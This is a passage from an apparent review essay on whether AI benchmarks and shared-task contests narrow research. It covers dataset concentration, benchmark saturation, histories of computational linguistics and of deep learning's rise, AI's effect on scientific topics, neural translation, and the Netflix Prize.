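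Ott and colleagues come closer to counting research problems. Using Papers With Code records up to 2022, they analysed 3,765 benchmarks for 947 tasks in language and vision. Only 1,935 of the benchmarks, or 51%, had results from three or more points in time. The site recorded little or no later work on the rest.

Across all years, the top 10% of language datasets and the top 5% of vision datasets each accounted for half the use in their field. Older datasets have had longer to gain users, so Ott and colleagues also looked only at datasets with first results in 2018. In that group, the top 22% of language datasets and 21% of vision datasets accounted for half the use. Much of the overall imbalance may therefore come from differences in age.

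Other records show similar concentration. *Navigating Dataset Documentations in AI* (2024) reports that 82 of the 24,065 datasets on Hugging Face in March 2023 accounted for 80% of downloads. *AgentExpt* (2025) used software that reads papers directly and found 68,316 datasets used in 108,825 papers. That is about fifteen times as many datasets as Koch and colleagues found on Papers With Code, though some may be the same dataset under different names.

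Ott and colleagues' timeline of language research is evidence against the idea that benchmarks narrowed the range of problems. From 2015 to 2018, new benchmarks appeared fastest in question answering, information extraction, text classification and summarisation, which is a standard example of a task with open-ended output. In 2018 and 2019, researchers created benchmarks for a wide variety of other tasks. They kept reporting new best results on every language task once it was established. New benchmarks appeared more slowly in 2020, and most of those concerned inference and reasoning.

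However, their map of these results leaves out benchmarks with fewer than three results and tasks with only one data point. Of the 346 language tasks, 149 had no benchmark with results from three or more points in time. A task that researchers tried once and dropped would therefore be missing from the map, and critics would say those are the tasks to worry about. The finding that no task died applies only to tasks that had already attracted a following.

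Ott and colleagues also compared 20 heavily used datasets with 20 little-used ones to see what the popular ones had in common. Seven of the popular datasets had their own leaderboard, and none of the unpopular ones did. Half of the popular datasets had a first or last author from a leading company or university, compared with a fifth of the unpopular ones. But only two of the popular datasets came out of a competition, compared with three of the unpopular ones. This is the most direct evidence in these studies on whether competitions cause the concentration, and it doesn't support the idea. With only five competition datasets in total, though, the comparison could easily have missed a real effect. The difference in leaderboards is much clearer, although people are probably more likely to build a leaderboard for a dataset they expect to be popular.

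Winning a prize does not guarantee that a dataset will be used. In education research, *Open Datasets in Learning Analytics* (2026) found that 204 papers at three conferences had used 172 open datasets a total of 286 times. One prize-winning dataset appeared in only one paper.

### Benchmarks that wear out

Concentration does less harm if researchers leave a benchmark when it stops being informative. Saturation is the point at which the scores of the best systems are so close that the benchmark no longer separates them. Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, measured it on 60 text benchmarks for language models. They compared the best score $s_1$ with the fifth-best $s_5$ and asked whether the gap was larger than chance variation would produce. With $n$ test items, their index is

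$$S = \exp\left[-\left(\frac{s_1 - s_5}{SE}\right)^2\right],\qquad SE = \sqrt{\frac{s_1(1-s_1) + s_5(1-s_5)}{\sqrt{n}}}$$

An index near 1 means that the leading models have nearly the same score. If a benchmark has 10,000 items, and the top model scores 90% and the fifth 88%, the standard error $SE$ is about 0.044 and the index is 0.82, which Akhtar and colleagues class as high. If the fifth model scored 80%, the index would be 0.02.

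By this measure, 29 of the 60 benchmarks had high or very high saturation (an index of at least 0.7). That count depends heavily on how the formula calculates the standard error. The usual standard error divides the variance by $n$, but this one divides it by $\sqrt{n}$. In the example, the usual version would make the error ten times smaller and the index nearly zero, so the same benchmark would count as fully able to separate the models. Akhtar and colleagues used the square root so that a few enormous benchmarks would not dominate the results. When they tried $n$ instead, only 18% of the benchmarks stayed in the same one of five categories, but the order from most to least saturated hardly changed. Comparisons between kinds of benchmark are therefore more trustworthy than the claim that about half are saturated.

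Older benchmarks tended to be more saturated, though the trend with age alone was modest and not statistically significant. In a model that combined all the factors, age and test set size were the most consistent predictors. The effect of size is partly built into the index, since more items mean a smaller standard error. The 28 benchmarks with closed answers, such as multiple choice, were about as saturated as the 31 that required open-ended responses, so these results give little reason to expect that open-ended questions will extend a benchmark's useful life.

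Akhtar and colleagues point out that saturation can also be good news if it means that models have mastered the task. But researchers may keep competing over differences that are mostly noise.

Researchers do sometimes switch benchmarks. *Multi-Dimensional Knowledge Profiling with Large-Scale Literature Database and Hierarchical Retrieval* (2026) tracks dataset use at 22 conferences from 2020 to 2025. Use of ImageNet peaked in 2022, and use of the language-model tests MATH and GSM8K (mathematics problems) and MMLU (multiple-choice questions on many subjects) rose sharply from 2023. The subject matter changed, but a computer can score all of these tests by comparing each answer with a key.

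In other fields, researchers keep using old benchmarks. Graph learning studies data in the form of networks, such as web pages and the links between them. Ritzert (2026), in *A Living Leaderboard for Graph Machine Learning*, used language models to extract 27,723 results on 111 datasets from 885 papers. One group of older datasets, including Texas, Cornell and Squirrel, has known faults. The datasets are small, test data leak into training, and on several of them a simple neural network that ignores the links does as well as methods designed to use them. Even so, among 2025 papers that used at least one of five major groups of datasets, 42.4% used this one. Its popularity was rising although better replacements existed. By contrast, an older collection from Dortmund was losing users.

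Ritzert's results also give some support to leaderboards. About two-thirds of the papers compared their new method with an older one whose published score was worse than the best on record, which makes the new method look better than it is. This happened less often on a set of benchmarks whose organisers keep a public leaderboard, where researchers can easily look up the best score.

### Benchmarks and metrics since 2025

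Companies that develop language models use a wide range of benchmarks. Akhtar and colleagues found 190 in 61 model reports released between 2022 and 2025. *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (2026) argues that there is too little concentration, because leading developers have no common set of tests and each publishes results that favor its own model. Speech laboratories had a similar problem in March 1987.

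*Measuring what Matters* (2025), a review of language-model benchmarks, found that 38.2% of them reused material from earlier benchmarks or from exams for humans. The number of benchmarks therefore overstates the variety of what they test.

A few institutions can dominate language-model benchmarks even as the benchmarks cover more subjects. Cebrian, Kito and Castro Fernandez (2025), in *Emergent evaluation hubs in a decentralizing large language model ecosystem*, scored benchmarks by their citations and their popularity among programmers, then divided the credit among the creators' institutions. Three institutions received nearly half. They give a Gini coefficient of 0.89, but their table of robustness checks starts from 0.675, so the exact degree of inequality is unclear. They found no significant trend in inequality over time. The number of benchmark categories grew from one in 2016 to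 fourteen in 2024, and came to include safety, programming and factual accuracy.

Cebrian and colleagues also simulated researchers who prefer popular benchmarks but grow tired of overused ones. In the simulation, a steady supply of new benchmarks reduced concentration far more than a stronger dislike of overused ones did. Koch and colleagues' data suggest that this result may be too hopeful, because task communities tended to use the datasets they had created less than the ones they had borrowed. Koch and colleagues recommend funding less wealthy institutions to make high-quality datasets, but doubt that more datasets alone would diversify use.

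Metrics vary by community even when systems produce the same type of output. *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation* (2025) analysed 2,610 papers from three conferences, focusing on systems that choose between two labels. Accuracy appeared in 56% of the relevant papers at a general machine learning conference but 34% at a health conference, where 79% used a metric of how well a system ranks true cases above false ones. Human judgement is rare even where the subject seems to call for it. *From Sentiment Classification to Actionable and Responsible Feedback* (2026) reviews 421 studies of software that analyses students' comments on their teachers. Two-thirds used classification metrics, and only eight reported human evaluation as a metric.

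*SLR-Eval* (2026) provides the recent count most relevant to the complaint about easily scored problems. It surveys the public coding benchmarks that six leading developers reported for 39 model releases between October 2025 and October 2026. The developers reported 26 benchmarks, a fairly wide selection, but 24 of them specify what a program should do and test whether it does it. Of the other two, one grades answers to questions about existing code, and the other includes some code review. According to their public documentation, none evaluates whether the required behaviour is a good idea. Deciding what a program should do is a large part of real software work, and it is hard to score because competent people disagree about it. *SLR-Eval* is itself a benchmark for this neglected problem, so its creators had a reason to look for the gap. Their survey also leaves out the private tests that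 developers run on their own models, which may be broader.

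## Histories of whole fields: topics, methods and people

Contest entries and dataset counts cover less than a decade. Competitions may affect a field more slowly than that, by bringing in newcomers or leaving an unfashionable idea without students. A few researchers have therefore traced whole fields over decades, using archives of papers and interviews with the people who wrote them.

### Computational linguistics before, during and after the contests

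In *Towards a Computational History of the ACL* (2012), Anderson, McFarland and Jurafsky studied the archive of the Association for Computational Linguistics, the main professional society for research on language and computers. The archive held about 13,000 papers by about 11,000 authors, and the study used the papers from 1980 to 2008. The US government ran a dense series of contests in the middle of this period, so the papers allow a before-and-after comparison.

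In the Message Understanding Conferences (MUC), systems read messages about events and filled in the slots of a template. Only those who entered the contest could attend. In the Air Travel Information System (ATIS) evaluations, which ran every year from 1990 to 1994, people asked a computer about flight times and fares. DARPA also held workshops on speech and language from 1989 to 1994 and strongly encouraged its grant holders to take part.

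Anderson and colleagues used a topic model, a program that finds groups of words that tend to appear in the same papers. One group included "template", "slot" and "message", and clearly came from MUC. They set the number of topics at 100, and two senior researchers discarded 27 that had no real subject, such as a group of pronouns, and named the other 73. If the model attributed at least a tenth of a paper to a topic, the paper counted towards that topic and its authors counted as working on it that year.

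"Towards a Computational History of the ACL: 1980–2008" counts how many people worked on each pair of topics, such as parsing and speech recognition, in each year. It then groups years with similar counts into four eras: 1980–1988, 1989–1994, 1995–2001 and 2002–2008. In the third era, no year closely resembled any other. The second era coincides with the main run of government contests, although the model was not given their dates.

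Researchers traced movement between topics by counting authors who worked on one topic in a three-year window and on another in the next. In the early 1980s, most movement was between early work on language understanding and linguistic subjects such as syntax and formal grammar. Around 1990, many authors moved into the contest topics. Some moved from MUC to evaluation methods, and later to finding names in text, where a program learns from examples that linguists have labelled. By the 2000s, authors were moving through statistical parsing into translation and sentiment analysis. The contests thus connected the field's older linguistic work to its newer statistical work.

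This is good evidence that contests redirected research, but weaker evidence that they narrowed it. A field whose topics change little from year to year could have thirty active topics or three. Anderson and colleagues did not divide their counts by the size of the field, so they also can't show whether the linguistic topics lost researchers or were only outnumbered. Among open-ended problems, summarisation and dialogue belong to a group of topics that grew after the contests, while text generation belongs with the older linguistic subjects.

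The effect on topics was also partly temporary. Once the contests and workshops ended, the field largely stopped publishing on the contest topics. The effect on people lasted longer. Anderson and colleagues measured it with the overlap between the set $A$ of authors who published in one three-year window and the set $B$ who published in the next:

$$J = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}$$

If two time windows each have 100 authors and 50 of them appear in both, the overlap is 50/150, or 0.33. The study counted only authors with at least ten papers, to exclude people who were only briefly in the field, though the trend was similar without this limit. The overlap jumped when the contests began and fell when they ended, but it stayed above its 1980s level. It then rose throughout the final era, when there was no comparable run of government contests but industry interest was growing.

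Anderson and colleagues also looked at the 50 most prolific authors whose first paper in the archive dates from 1989, 25 of whom were speech researchers. After the contests, 16 of the 25 never published at the society's conferences again. The other nine stayed, mostly by adapting their work to language topics. Anderson and colleagues conclude that a large percentage remained, but their figure is 36%.

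Some of these newcomers had probably worked on speech for years and published elsewhere. If so, their arrival in 1989 partly reflects a change in where they published, since DARPA had just begun holding workshops that brought the two communities together. Part of the jump in overlap may also come from grant holders who wrote a workshop paper every year. Even so, the nine who stayed changed what they worked on. The contests brought speech and language researchers into contact, and some methods and people moved permanently from one field to the other, which a count of topics alone would not show.

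### Koch and Peterson's monoculture

Koch and Peterson cover a longer period, from the founding of AI research in 1956 to 2021, and a broader field. They draw on 45 interviews with researchers, officials and executives, on archives, and on publication counts. Their history suggests that research before the contests was varied in its ideas but fairly closed to outsiders. Leading researchers disagreed about whether intelligence came from logic, rules of thumb, many small modules or networks like those in the brain, and they had no agreed way to settle the question. DARPA gave the Massachusetts Institute of Technology $2.2 million in 1963 and kept giving grants of two to three million dollars a year to a few leading universities. Edward Feigenbaum, who developed expert systems (programs that encode specialists' knowledge as rules), recalled an "in" group made up of the leaders' students.

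After DARPA introduced its contests in 1987, predictive accuracy became the main test of a method, but for the next 25 years it was not the only one. The first editor of the field's first journal asked for theoretical and psychological evaluation as well as experiments. Papers often included a learning curve, which plots accuracy against the number of training examples and so rewards methods that need little data. Theorists studied how simplicity helps a model perform well on new cases. Several families of methods thrived, including decision trees, Bayesian networks, support vector machines and neural networks. All were reasonably competitive on accuracy, and each had different strengths.

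Koch and Peterson argue that this balance ended when AlexNet won the 2012 ImageNet contest. AlexNet's design was close to that of LeNet, a neural network from 1989. But LeNet had three hidden layers and about 10,000 parameters, the numbers a network learns, while AlexNet had eight hidden layers and 60 million parameters. Researchers concluded that they could raise their scores by building larger networks and training them on more data. Small improvements were already the safe way to publish, and researchers now had a reliable way to produce them.

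Nobody could easily explain why large networks worked, so reviewers and theorists had less to say about them, and scores counted for more. In the abstract of a revised version of the paper, *The Social Structure of Scientific Evaluation*, Koch and Peterson describe a symbiosis in which benchmarking rewarded large networks for their accuracy, and the difficulty of explaining the networks weakened the alternatives to benchmarking. They call the result a monoculture, a field committed to a single approach.

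Accepting an award in 2017, Ali Rahimi and Ben Recht compared deep learning to alchemy. Yann LeCun, who had designed LeNet, replied with the joke about someone who looks for lost keys under a streetlight because the light is better there. He applied it to researchers who stuck to methods they could analyse mathematically and ignored others that worked better. Critics of benchmarks apply the same joke to researchers who stick to what they can score. Both uses are fair, since any rule for judging research makes some ideas easier to notice than others.

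To measure the change in methods, Koch and Peterson searched 90,000 papers from 14 leading AI conferences between 1993 and 2018 for keywords linked to five approaches. They estimated how often papers on each approach appeared and when that rate changed. Papers on deep learning began to increase rapidly in 2013, while the other approaches stagnated.

They say the other approaches had effectively faded away. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?*, a 2025 review, repeats this more strongly, saying that several older methods "rapidly faded away". The estimated rates show a milder change, with a steady output of papers on the older methods while the field grew.

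In *Persistence Paradox in Dynamic Science*, Bao, Lu and Li (2026) followed more than 5,000 scientists who had published at top machine learning venues in the decade before AlexNet. As the leading venues increasingly favoured deep learning, scientists who were already successful or belonged to established teams adapted more slowly. Most of the scientists changed direction moderately. Those who stayed close to their earlier work tended to publish more papers, but after 2012 their papers had less citation impact.

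This pattern fits a field in which experienced researchers kept using some of their old methods while most of the growth went into deep learning, rather than one in which most researchers abandoned the old methods. It also suggests that the field rewarded change through citations, which scientists notice whether or not they enter contests. However, the comparison is complicated because researchers chose whether to change direction, and those who did may have differed in other ways from those who didn't.

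How narrow the field looks also depends on the categories. "Deep learning" includes networks for images, sequences of words and data in the form of graphs, so a finer classification would show more variety. Koch and Peterson respond that almost nobody introduced a major new design between 2017 and 2021. They support this with interviews, but their counts stop in 2018.

The range of problems may have grown even if methods converged. Koch and Peterson acknowledge that large networks now handle open-ended work such as taking doctors' notes and designing websites. They consider this perhaps the best argument for a monoculture, because it brought the field closer to its original goal of general intelligence than decades of free exploration had.

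### Chips, data and company money

Koch and Peterson attribute the monoculture to benchmarking, but also to faster chips, larger datasets and investment by technology companies. These causes arrived at different times, which gives a rough way to separate them.

| Cause | When it arrived | What it explains | What it leaves unexplained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmarking | From 1987 | Why accuracy counted for so much | Why many methods thrived for 25 years |
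| Graphics processors | Used for neural networks from 2007 | Why large networks became practical | Why other virtues lost influence |
| Large datasets | ImageNet, 2009 | Why large networks beat their rivals | Why researchers in general took notice in 2012 |
| Company investment | Google Brain 2011, Facebook's laboratory 2013 | Why the field kept scaling up | Why neural networks won in 2012 |

Benchmarking alone was not enough to create a monoculture. Researchers inside and outside DARPA's programmes had standard datasets for 25 years before deep learning took over. According to the textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021), the graduate student David Aha set up the UCI repository, a public collection of machine learning datasets, and ranking algorithms by their results on held-out data became the core of applied research. Methods remained varied as long as several scored about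 equally well.

Graphics processors and larger datasets moved the field towards neural networks. In 2007 Andrew Ng and his students showed that graphics processors could train neural networks far faster than ordinary chips. ImageNet supplied 1.3 million labelled photographs, more than any academic group had labelled before. Support vector machines and Bayesian models could not make as much use of either the processors or the data. The field would probably have moved towards neural networks even if it had judged accuracy in some way other than shared tasks, for example by trying methods in products.

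Companies had their own reasons to scale up. Google and Facebook already had vast amounts of data and computing power, and a larger network was a fairly predictable way to improve a product. A principal scientist at Apple told Koch and Peterson that adding data and computation guaranteed at least some improvement, while an intellectual breakthrough was unpredictable. An investor who wants reliable returns would therefore prefer scaling even without a leaderboard. In 2022, Google, Microsoft and Meta spent at least $20 billion on AI research, compared with a little over $6 billion from the US government.

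*From inference to prediction* (2026) studied which machine learning techniques scientists use in four broad domains, including health, life and social sciences. Since 2015, deep learning has grown faster than total scientific output in all four, while logistic and linear regression have grown more slowly or not at all. Researchers have long used regression to estimate how much one factor affects another, so these trends also look like a shift from explanation to prediction. Most medical and social scientists do not publish by beating a best score, so the shift probably did not require leaderboards in those fields.

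The check is imperfect because these scientists borrowed methods that AI researchers had refined on benchmarks. Koch and Peterson expect such borrowing, and predict that benchmarking will spread along with the models because nobody has another way to evaluate a system they can't explain. Still, the check suggests that useful methods can spread and statistically crowd out others without a contest in each field.

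*Cultural Evolution and Deep Learning*, a University of Chicago page on Bernard Koch's research, describes the shift from peer review to benchmarking as "pivotal" in the field's "collapse on deep learning". The history supports a more limited claim, that benchmarks made a large gain in accuracy hard to ignore and small gains easy to publish. Chips and data produced the large gain, and company money sustained it. Nobody can say how far the field would have converged if it had had the same chips, data and money but judged papers differently.

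### The range of topics in AI research

Methods and topics can narrow separately. Klinger, Mateos-Garcia and Statholoupoulos (2020) studied topics in *A narrowing of AI research?*. They used categories and characteristic terms to identify the AI papers among 1.84 million articles from a large online repository of preprints. Of these AI papers, 60% appeared after 2018. They then used a topic model, similar in purpose to that of Anderson and colleagues, to find 750 topics in the abstracts, and kept 557 after removing generic and uninterpretable ones.

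They then calculated diversity in three ways, because a field can be varied in more than one sense. Measures of balance, such as the sum of squared shares that Boudreau and Lakhani used for programming approaches, ask how evenly papers are spread over topics. Weitzman's measure considers only how different the topics are from one another, however small some of them may be. The Rao–Stirling measure combines the two. With $p_i$ for the share of topic $i$ and $d_{ij}$ for the distance between topics $i$ and $j$, which Klinger and colleagues based on how often the topics occur in the same papers, it is

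$$D = \sum_{i \neq j} p_i\, p_j\, d_{ij}$$

Suppose a field has three topics, each at a distance of 1 from the others. If each has a third of the papers, $D$ is 0.67. If one topic grows to 80% and the others shrink to 10% each, $D$ falls to 0.34. Weitzman's measure stays the same, since all three topics still exist.

Klinger and colleagues found that the diversity of AI research had stagnated in recent years, even as the number of papers grew rapidly. Topics related to computer vision, language, security, robotics and the social effects of AI grew quickly in relative importance, while symbolic methods, which work with explicit rules and concepts, declined. Research involving companies tended to be less diverse and more influential than academic research. Company researchers specialised in deep learning that needs large amounts of data and computing, and did less work on other methods, ethics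 and uses in health.

Stagnant diversity is a milder result than the paper's title might suggest. A larger field with the same diversity covers at least as many topics as before, with more people working on most of them. Critics could still argue that a field growing this fast should have become more varied, especially as people arrived from other subjects.

Klinger and colleagues do not isolate the effect of shared tasks. Their data include each paper's abstract, date, categories, citations and institutions, but not whether it came out of a contest or reported a benchmark score. Most of the explanations they discuss do not depend on competitions either. One is that a method becomes more attractive as more people build tools for it. Another, from a model by the economist Daron Acemoglu, is that researchers have strong incentives to improve the dominant technology even when society would benefit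 from preserving an alternative, because they would capture little of that benefit themselves.

### AI tools and the range of topics in natural science

In *Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists' impact but contract science's focus* (2026), Hao, Xu and colleagues trained a language model to pick out papers that used AI from 41.3 million papers in biology, medicine, chemistry, physics, materials science and geology, dated 1980 to 2025. The model identified 310,957 such papers, or 0.75%. Scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers as those who did not and received nearly five times as many citations.

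To measure the range of topics, Hao and colleagues used another model that turns each paper's title and abstract into a point in a space with 768 dimensions, so that papers on similar subjects lie close together. For a sample of $n$ papers at points $p_1, \dots, p_n$, with $c$ as their average, they defined the "knowledge extent" as the distance from the centre to the farthest paper:

$$KE = \max_{1 \le i \le n} \lVert p_i - c \rVert$$

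Samples of AI papers covered a median range of topics 4.63% smaller than samples of other papers did. The difference appeared in all six disciplines and in more than 70% of over 200 subfields. AI papers were also more concentrated on particular problems, and papers that cited the same AI paper were 22% less likely to engage with one another's work.

Hao and colleagues conclude that the adoption of AI shrinks the range of topics that scientists study, but their comparison shows only that papers using AI cover a smaller range than papers that don't. Suppose a field publishes 1,000 papers on 100 topics, and ten more papers apply AI to five of those topics. The AI papers cover a smaller range, but the field still covers 100 topics. It narrows only if scientists drop other topics to write the AI papers. Papers that share any one tool may also tend to be more alike than papers in general, since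 most tools suit some questions better than others.

Hao and colleagues also looked for reasons why scientists used AI more on some topics than on others. A topic's popularity, earlier impact and funding priority explained almost nothing, but the availability of data seemed to matter a good deal. Shared tasks also supply ready-made data, so they could attract researchers in a similar way. Hao and colleagues add that topics with little data include questions about the origins of natural phenomena, which they worry scientists will neglect.

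They do not isolate shared tasks either. They excluded computer science and mathematics to separate the use of AI from its development, which also removed the field where contests and benchmarks are most common. They accept that they can't fully establish cause and effect.

Other evidence points in the opposite direction. *Does Artificial Intelligence Advance Science?* (2026) associates the adoption of AI with greater novelty and more citations, particularly where scientists adapt AI to their own subject. Novel papers can still cluster on a limited range of subjects, so this result is compatible with a narrowing of research. Hill and Stein (2026), in *How Artificial Intelligence Shapes Science*, studied AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins. After its release, basic research on proteins whose structures had been unknown rose by 15 to 40% relative to research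 on proteins with known structures. AlphaFold drew scientists towards neglected subjects, apparently by supplying information they had lacked. Hill and Stein have so far found no similar change in early drug development.

### Neural networks around 2000

Critics who claim that benchmarks suppress good ideas often cite the history of neural networks, which were out of fashion by the early 2000s and now dominate the field. Lotfi and colleagues cite it in their argument about ideas whose value appears late.

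Neural networks had already gone through a worse decline, which benchmarks did not cause. In 1969 Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert published *Perceptrons*, which proved that the simple networks of the time could not solve a certain class of problems. The proof was correct but covered only a restricted kind of network. It and the authority of two leading scientists were enough to suppress interest until the late 1980s, when researchers showed that networks with hidden layers could overcome the limitation and popularised a practical way to train them.

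Neural networks declined a second time for mostly practical reasons. Koch and Peterson report that the networks were slow to train on the processors of the day and that custom parallel chips cost too much. Training also took repeated attempts and much fiddling, with no guarantee of finding the best solution. Many researchers preferred support vector machines, partly because they came with mathematical guarantees. Bao and colleagues similarly write that deep networks had a reputation for being impractical and lacking theoretical elegance.

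Accounts differ on how badly neural networks scored. Lotfi and colleagues describe them as weaker than support vector machines on the benchmarks of the late 1990s, while Koch and Peterson describe the main families of methods as reasonably competitive. If scores were close, theory and fashion probably determined how researchers treated neural networks, which might have been much the same without leaderboards. If the networks were clearly behind, benchmarks contributed to their decline, but the scores accurately reflected what networks could do with small datasets and slow computers.

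The contest that changed researchers' minds used a new benchmark, and AlexNet would have had much less room to show its advantage on the small datasets of the 1990s. This suggests that a field can suffer from using the same few datasets for too long, even if its method of comparison is sound. It also makes Koch and colleagues' finding that task communities increasingly concentrated on established datasets more worrying.

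AlexNet's win also overcame a prejudice among experts. In *Perspectives on the State and Future of Deep Learning* (2023), a set of interviews, the researcher Andrew Gordon Wilson recalls "a lot of stigma around deep learning". He thinks the field might have taken many more years to accept it without striking results on a benchmark that everyone understood. AlexNet's design was not new and no theory explained its success, so reviewers looking for novelty or theory would have had little reason to be impressed. Wilson's view is one person's judgement, but it fits the speed of the change, since the number of deep learning papers rose sharply the following year.

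The dates limit how much of the delay can be blamed on benchmarks. Ng's group showed what graphics processors could do in 2007, ImageNet appeared in 2009, and AlexNet won in 2012, so the field took about three to five years to change course once researchers had the chips and the data. Without both, even a field sympathetic to neural networks would have struggled to train one of AlexNet's size. But if more researchers had been working on neural networks in 2000, they would have had a reason to look for faster hardware and collect larger datasets, and they might have started using graphics processors and large datasets sooner.

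### Neural translation

The delay looks longer in translation, where the first neural approaches appeared in 1997 but succeeded only after 2014. They eventually replaced statistical systems, which learned likely translations of short phrases from existing texts, then chose and reordered those phrases to produce a translation.

Lotfi and colleagues blame part of the delay on the need to match these well-tuned rivals, but neural networks did not have to beat them at first. In an influential 2014 paper, Kyunghyun Cho and colleagues used a neural network to score phrases inside a conventional statistical system. The network could therefore be useful by making an established system slightly better, a kind of progress that benchmarks reward. Within two years, fully neural systems were among the best entries at WMT, the annual translation contest, and Google had begun to switch its public translation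 service to them.

The machine translation contest WMT also fits poorly with the criticism that shared tasks steer research toward easily scored problems. Its organisers asked people to judge the entries, while most researchers outside the contest relied on the word-overlap metric BLEU. BLEU may have favoured systems built from familiar phrases over neural systems that paraphrased more freely. If so, reliance on BLEU delayed neural translation, and WMT's human judging helped to end the delay. Researchers could test this by checking whether neural systems ranked higher with WMT's judges than with BLEU in the years when they were catching up.

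Part of this delay was also due to hardware, since the chips that made large networks practical came a decade after 1997. The revival of 2014 came about seven years later. Researchers probably spent some of that time finding better designs, since AlexNet's design for images did not carry over directly to sentences of varying length.

In both cases, the neglected method eventually scored better, and researchers adopted it within a few years despite their earlier doubts. A benchmark can delay such a method, especially while the datasets are too small or the metric is too crude to show its strengths, but it also gives the method's supporters a way to prove their case. This doesn't help methods whose strengths are not scored. A decision tree may be easier for a doctor to check than a neural network, and a Bayesian network may make its assumptions more explicit, but neither quality raises an accuracy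 score. These "white box" methods were fashionable in the 1980s and early 1990s, and contests on accuracy alone are unlikely to restore their standing among AI researchers. They are a better test of whether benchmarks cause lasting neglect than the two famous cases, in which the neglected method was eventually adopted. However, Koch and Peterson note that millions of data scientists and academics still use the methods of that period where large networks are impractical or other qualities matter more.

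## Case histories: recommendation, text generation, medical imaging and protein structure

The effects of contests are easier to trace in a single contest than across a whole field, where chips, money and fashion also influence research, because a single contest has a starting date, a scoring rule and a list of things that the rule leaves out. Sponsors often hope to change what researchers work on. For example, according to Raji and colleagues, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology spent more than $6.5 million between 1993 and 1998 on FERET, a face recognition challenge, because the Department of Defense wanted more people to work on the technology.

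Competition can also steer researchers towards one kind of solution. In the 1960s, AI researchers working on chess concentrated on programs that looked many moves ahead and assumed that the opponent would always choose the most damaging reply. Such programs won games, but Raji and colleagues, drawing on the historian Nathan Ensmenger, write that researchers neglected other problems and approaches as a result. Chess games have a clear winner, but chess research had no organiser or shared dataset, so it is only a rough parallel to a shared task.

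Raji and colleagues worry most about benchmarks that claim to test a general ability, such as ImageNet for vision and GLUE for language. Researchers treat a win on one as progress across a whole area, and the large training sets encourage large models. Raji and colleagues worry less about contests with a definite practical purpose. Most of the contests in recommendation, text generation, medical imaging and protein structure had such a purpose, but their effects differed greatly.

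### Recommendation and the Netflix Prize

In October 2006 Netflix, which then rented out DVDs by post, released 100 million film ratings from its customers. It offered $1 million to the first team that could predict withheld ratings 10% more accurately than its own software, and more than 5,000 teams registered. Netflix wanted better recommendations but needed something it could score, so it used the root-mean-square error of the predicted star ratings. In *Big & Personal*, written from inside the company, Amatriain (2013) called this target "a proxy question that was easier to evaluate and quantify".

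The table shows how the error fell on the hidden ratings used for the public leaderboard. The first figure comes from *Statistical Significance of the Netflix Challenge* (2012) and the others from *On the Difficulty of Evaluating Baselines* (Rendle, Zhang and Koren, 2019).

| Prediction | Error |
|---|---|
| Each film's average rating | 1.0540 |
| Netflix's own system | 0.9514 |
| Best entry, 2007 | 0.8712 |
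| Best entry, 2008 | 0.8616 |
| Winning entry, 2009 | 0.8554 |

The winners of the Netflix Prize improved on Netflix's system by about as much as that system improved on predicting each film's average rating. Teams made 84% of this gain in the first year and needed two more years for the rest. People do not rate films consistently, which limits how accurate any prediction can be. Amatriain thinks the prize threshold lay fairly close to this limit.

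Netflix adopted two methods from the first year of its competition. Matrix factorisation describes each customer and each film by a short list of numbers and predicts a high rating when the two lists match well. The other method was a type of neural network. A simple blend of the two had an error of about 0.88 and achieved three-quarters of the winning entry's improvement over Netflix's own system. The winning entry blended hundreds of models. Netflix tested some of the newer models and decided that the extra accuracy did not justify the engineering work.

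Predicting ratings is also a poor substitute for recommending films. Contestants gained accuracy by modelling how ratings vary with the date, because the test data gave the day of each rating. As Lathia (2009), in *Discussing the Netflix Prize*, pointed out, a working system does not know what its users will rate or when. Jannach, Resnick and colleagues (2016), in *Beyond Matrix Completion*, list several deeper problems:

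- People mostly rate films that they chose to watch, and are more likely to bother if they loved or hated them. A system that predicts these ratings well may do badly on films the user has never considered.
- The error measure counts every film equally. It hardly matters whether a film deserves one star or two if the system would never show it.
- The value of a recommendation depends on the others in the list. After one Harry Potter film, a second adds little.
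- A high rating is not always a reason to recommend something. Diners may give a Michelin-starred restaurant five stars, but a traveller on a tight budget will not want to see it.

One paper on recommendation suggests that the standard set-up and public ratings data may have drawn researchers away from other sources of information and other ways of judging recommendations. It also found little research on user interfaces and a huge amount on ranking items.

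Recommender research was already preoccupied with accuracy before the contest. A few months before it opened, McNee, Riedl and Konstan (2006) complained in *Being accurate is not enough* that most research had concentrated on accuracy, to the detriment of the field. *Recommender Systems: A Primer* (2023) says that researchers used error measures for almost two decades, and the first recommender systems appeared around 1994, so Netflix added money and data to work that was already under way. Research on the neglected subjects also continued. Jannach and colleagues describe significant progress over the previous ten years on systems that take account of time, place or mood, and considerable research on resisting fake ratings. They write that the prize "partially over-shadowed" other challenges, which is a weaker claim than saying that it crowded them out.

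Yehuda Koren, a member of the winning team, soon criticised the error measure. *Performance of Recommender Algorithms on Top-n Recommendation Tasks* (2010), which he co-wrote, tested how well systems pick out a few items that a user will like. Systems with lower error often did no better on this task. A crude method that gave everyone the same recommendations beat some common personalised systems and almost matched the sophisticated ones.

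Practice changed slowly. Introducing a workshop in 2012, Amatriain, Castells and colleagues wrote that rating error was still by far the dominant measure in offline tests, despite general agreement that it was not enough. *Exploring the Landscape of Recommender Systems Evaluation* (Bauer, Zangerle and Said, 2024) examined 57 papers from 2017 to 2022. Of these, 22 used precision, 17 used recall, and 20 used nDCG, which gives most credit for relevant items near the top of a list. Only seven used rating error. All 57 papers were about evaluation, so their authors probably knew the criticisms better than most researchers did.

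The newer measures come closer to what users see, but a computer can still calculate them from old data. Of the 57 papers, 38 reported offline experiments, 12 studied users and six tested live systems. In *We're Still Doing It (All) Wrong*, Said, Pera and Ekstrand (2025) object that offline tests reward a system for finding what a user found anyway. If the system suggests a better film the user never came across, the test counts this as a mistake. They also report that reviewers have objected to user studies for not showing an improved algorithm. Replacing the metric therefore widened the field less than critics had hoped.

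Some recommendation contests have tried to go beyond accuracy scores. The 2021 challenge at the field's main conference asked teams to predict how people would respond to tweets while treating the tweets' authors fairly, and the 2024 challenge, on news, included measures other than accuracy. An earlier series, NewsReel, let researchers test systems on live news readers. Said and colleagues write that researchers in the field have not consistently adopted these approaches.

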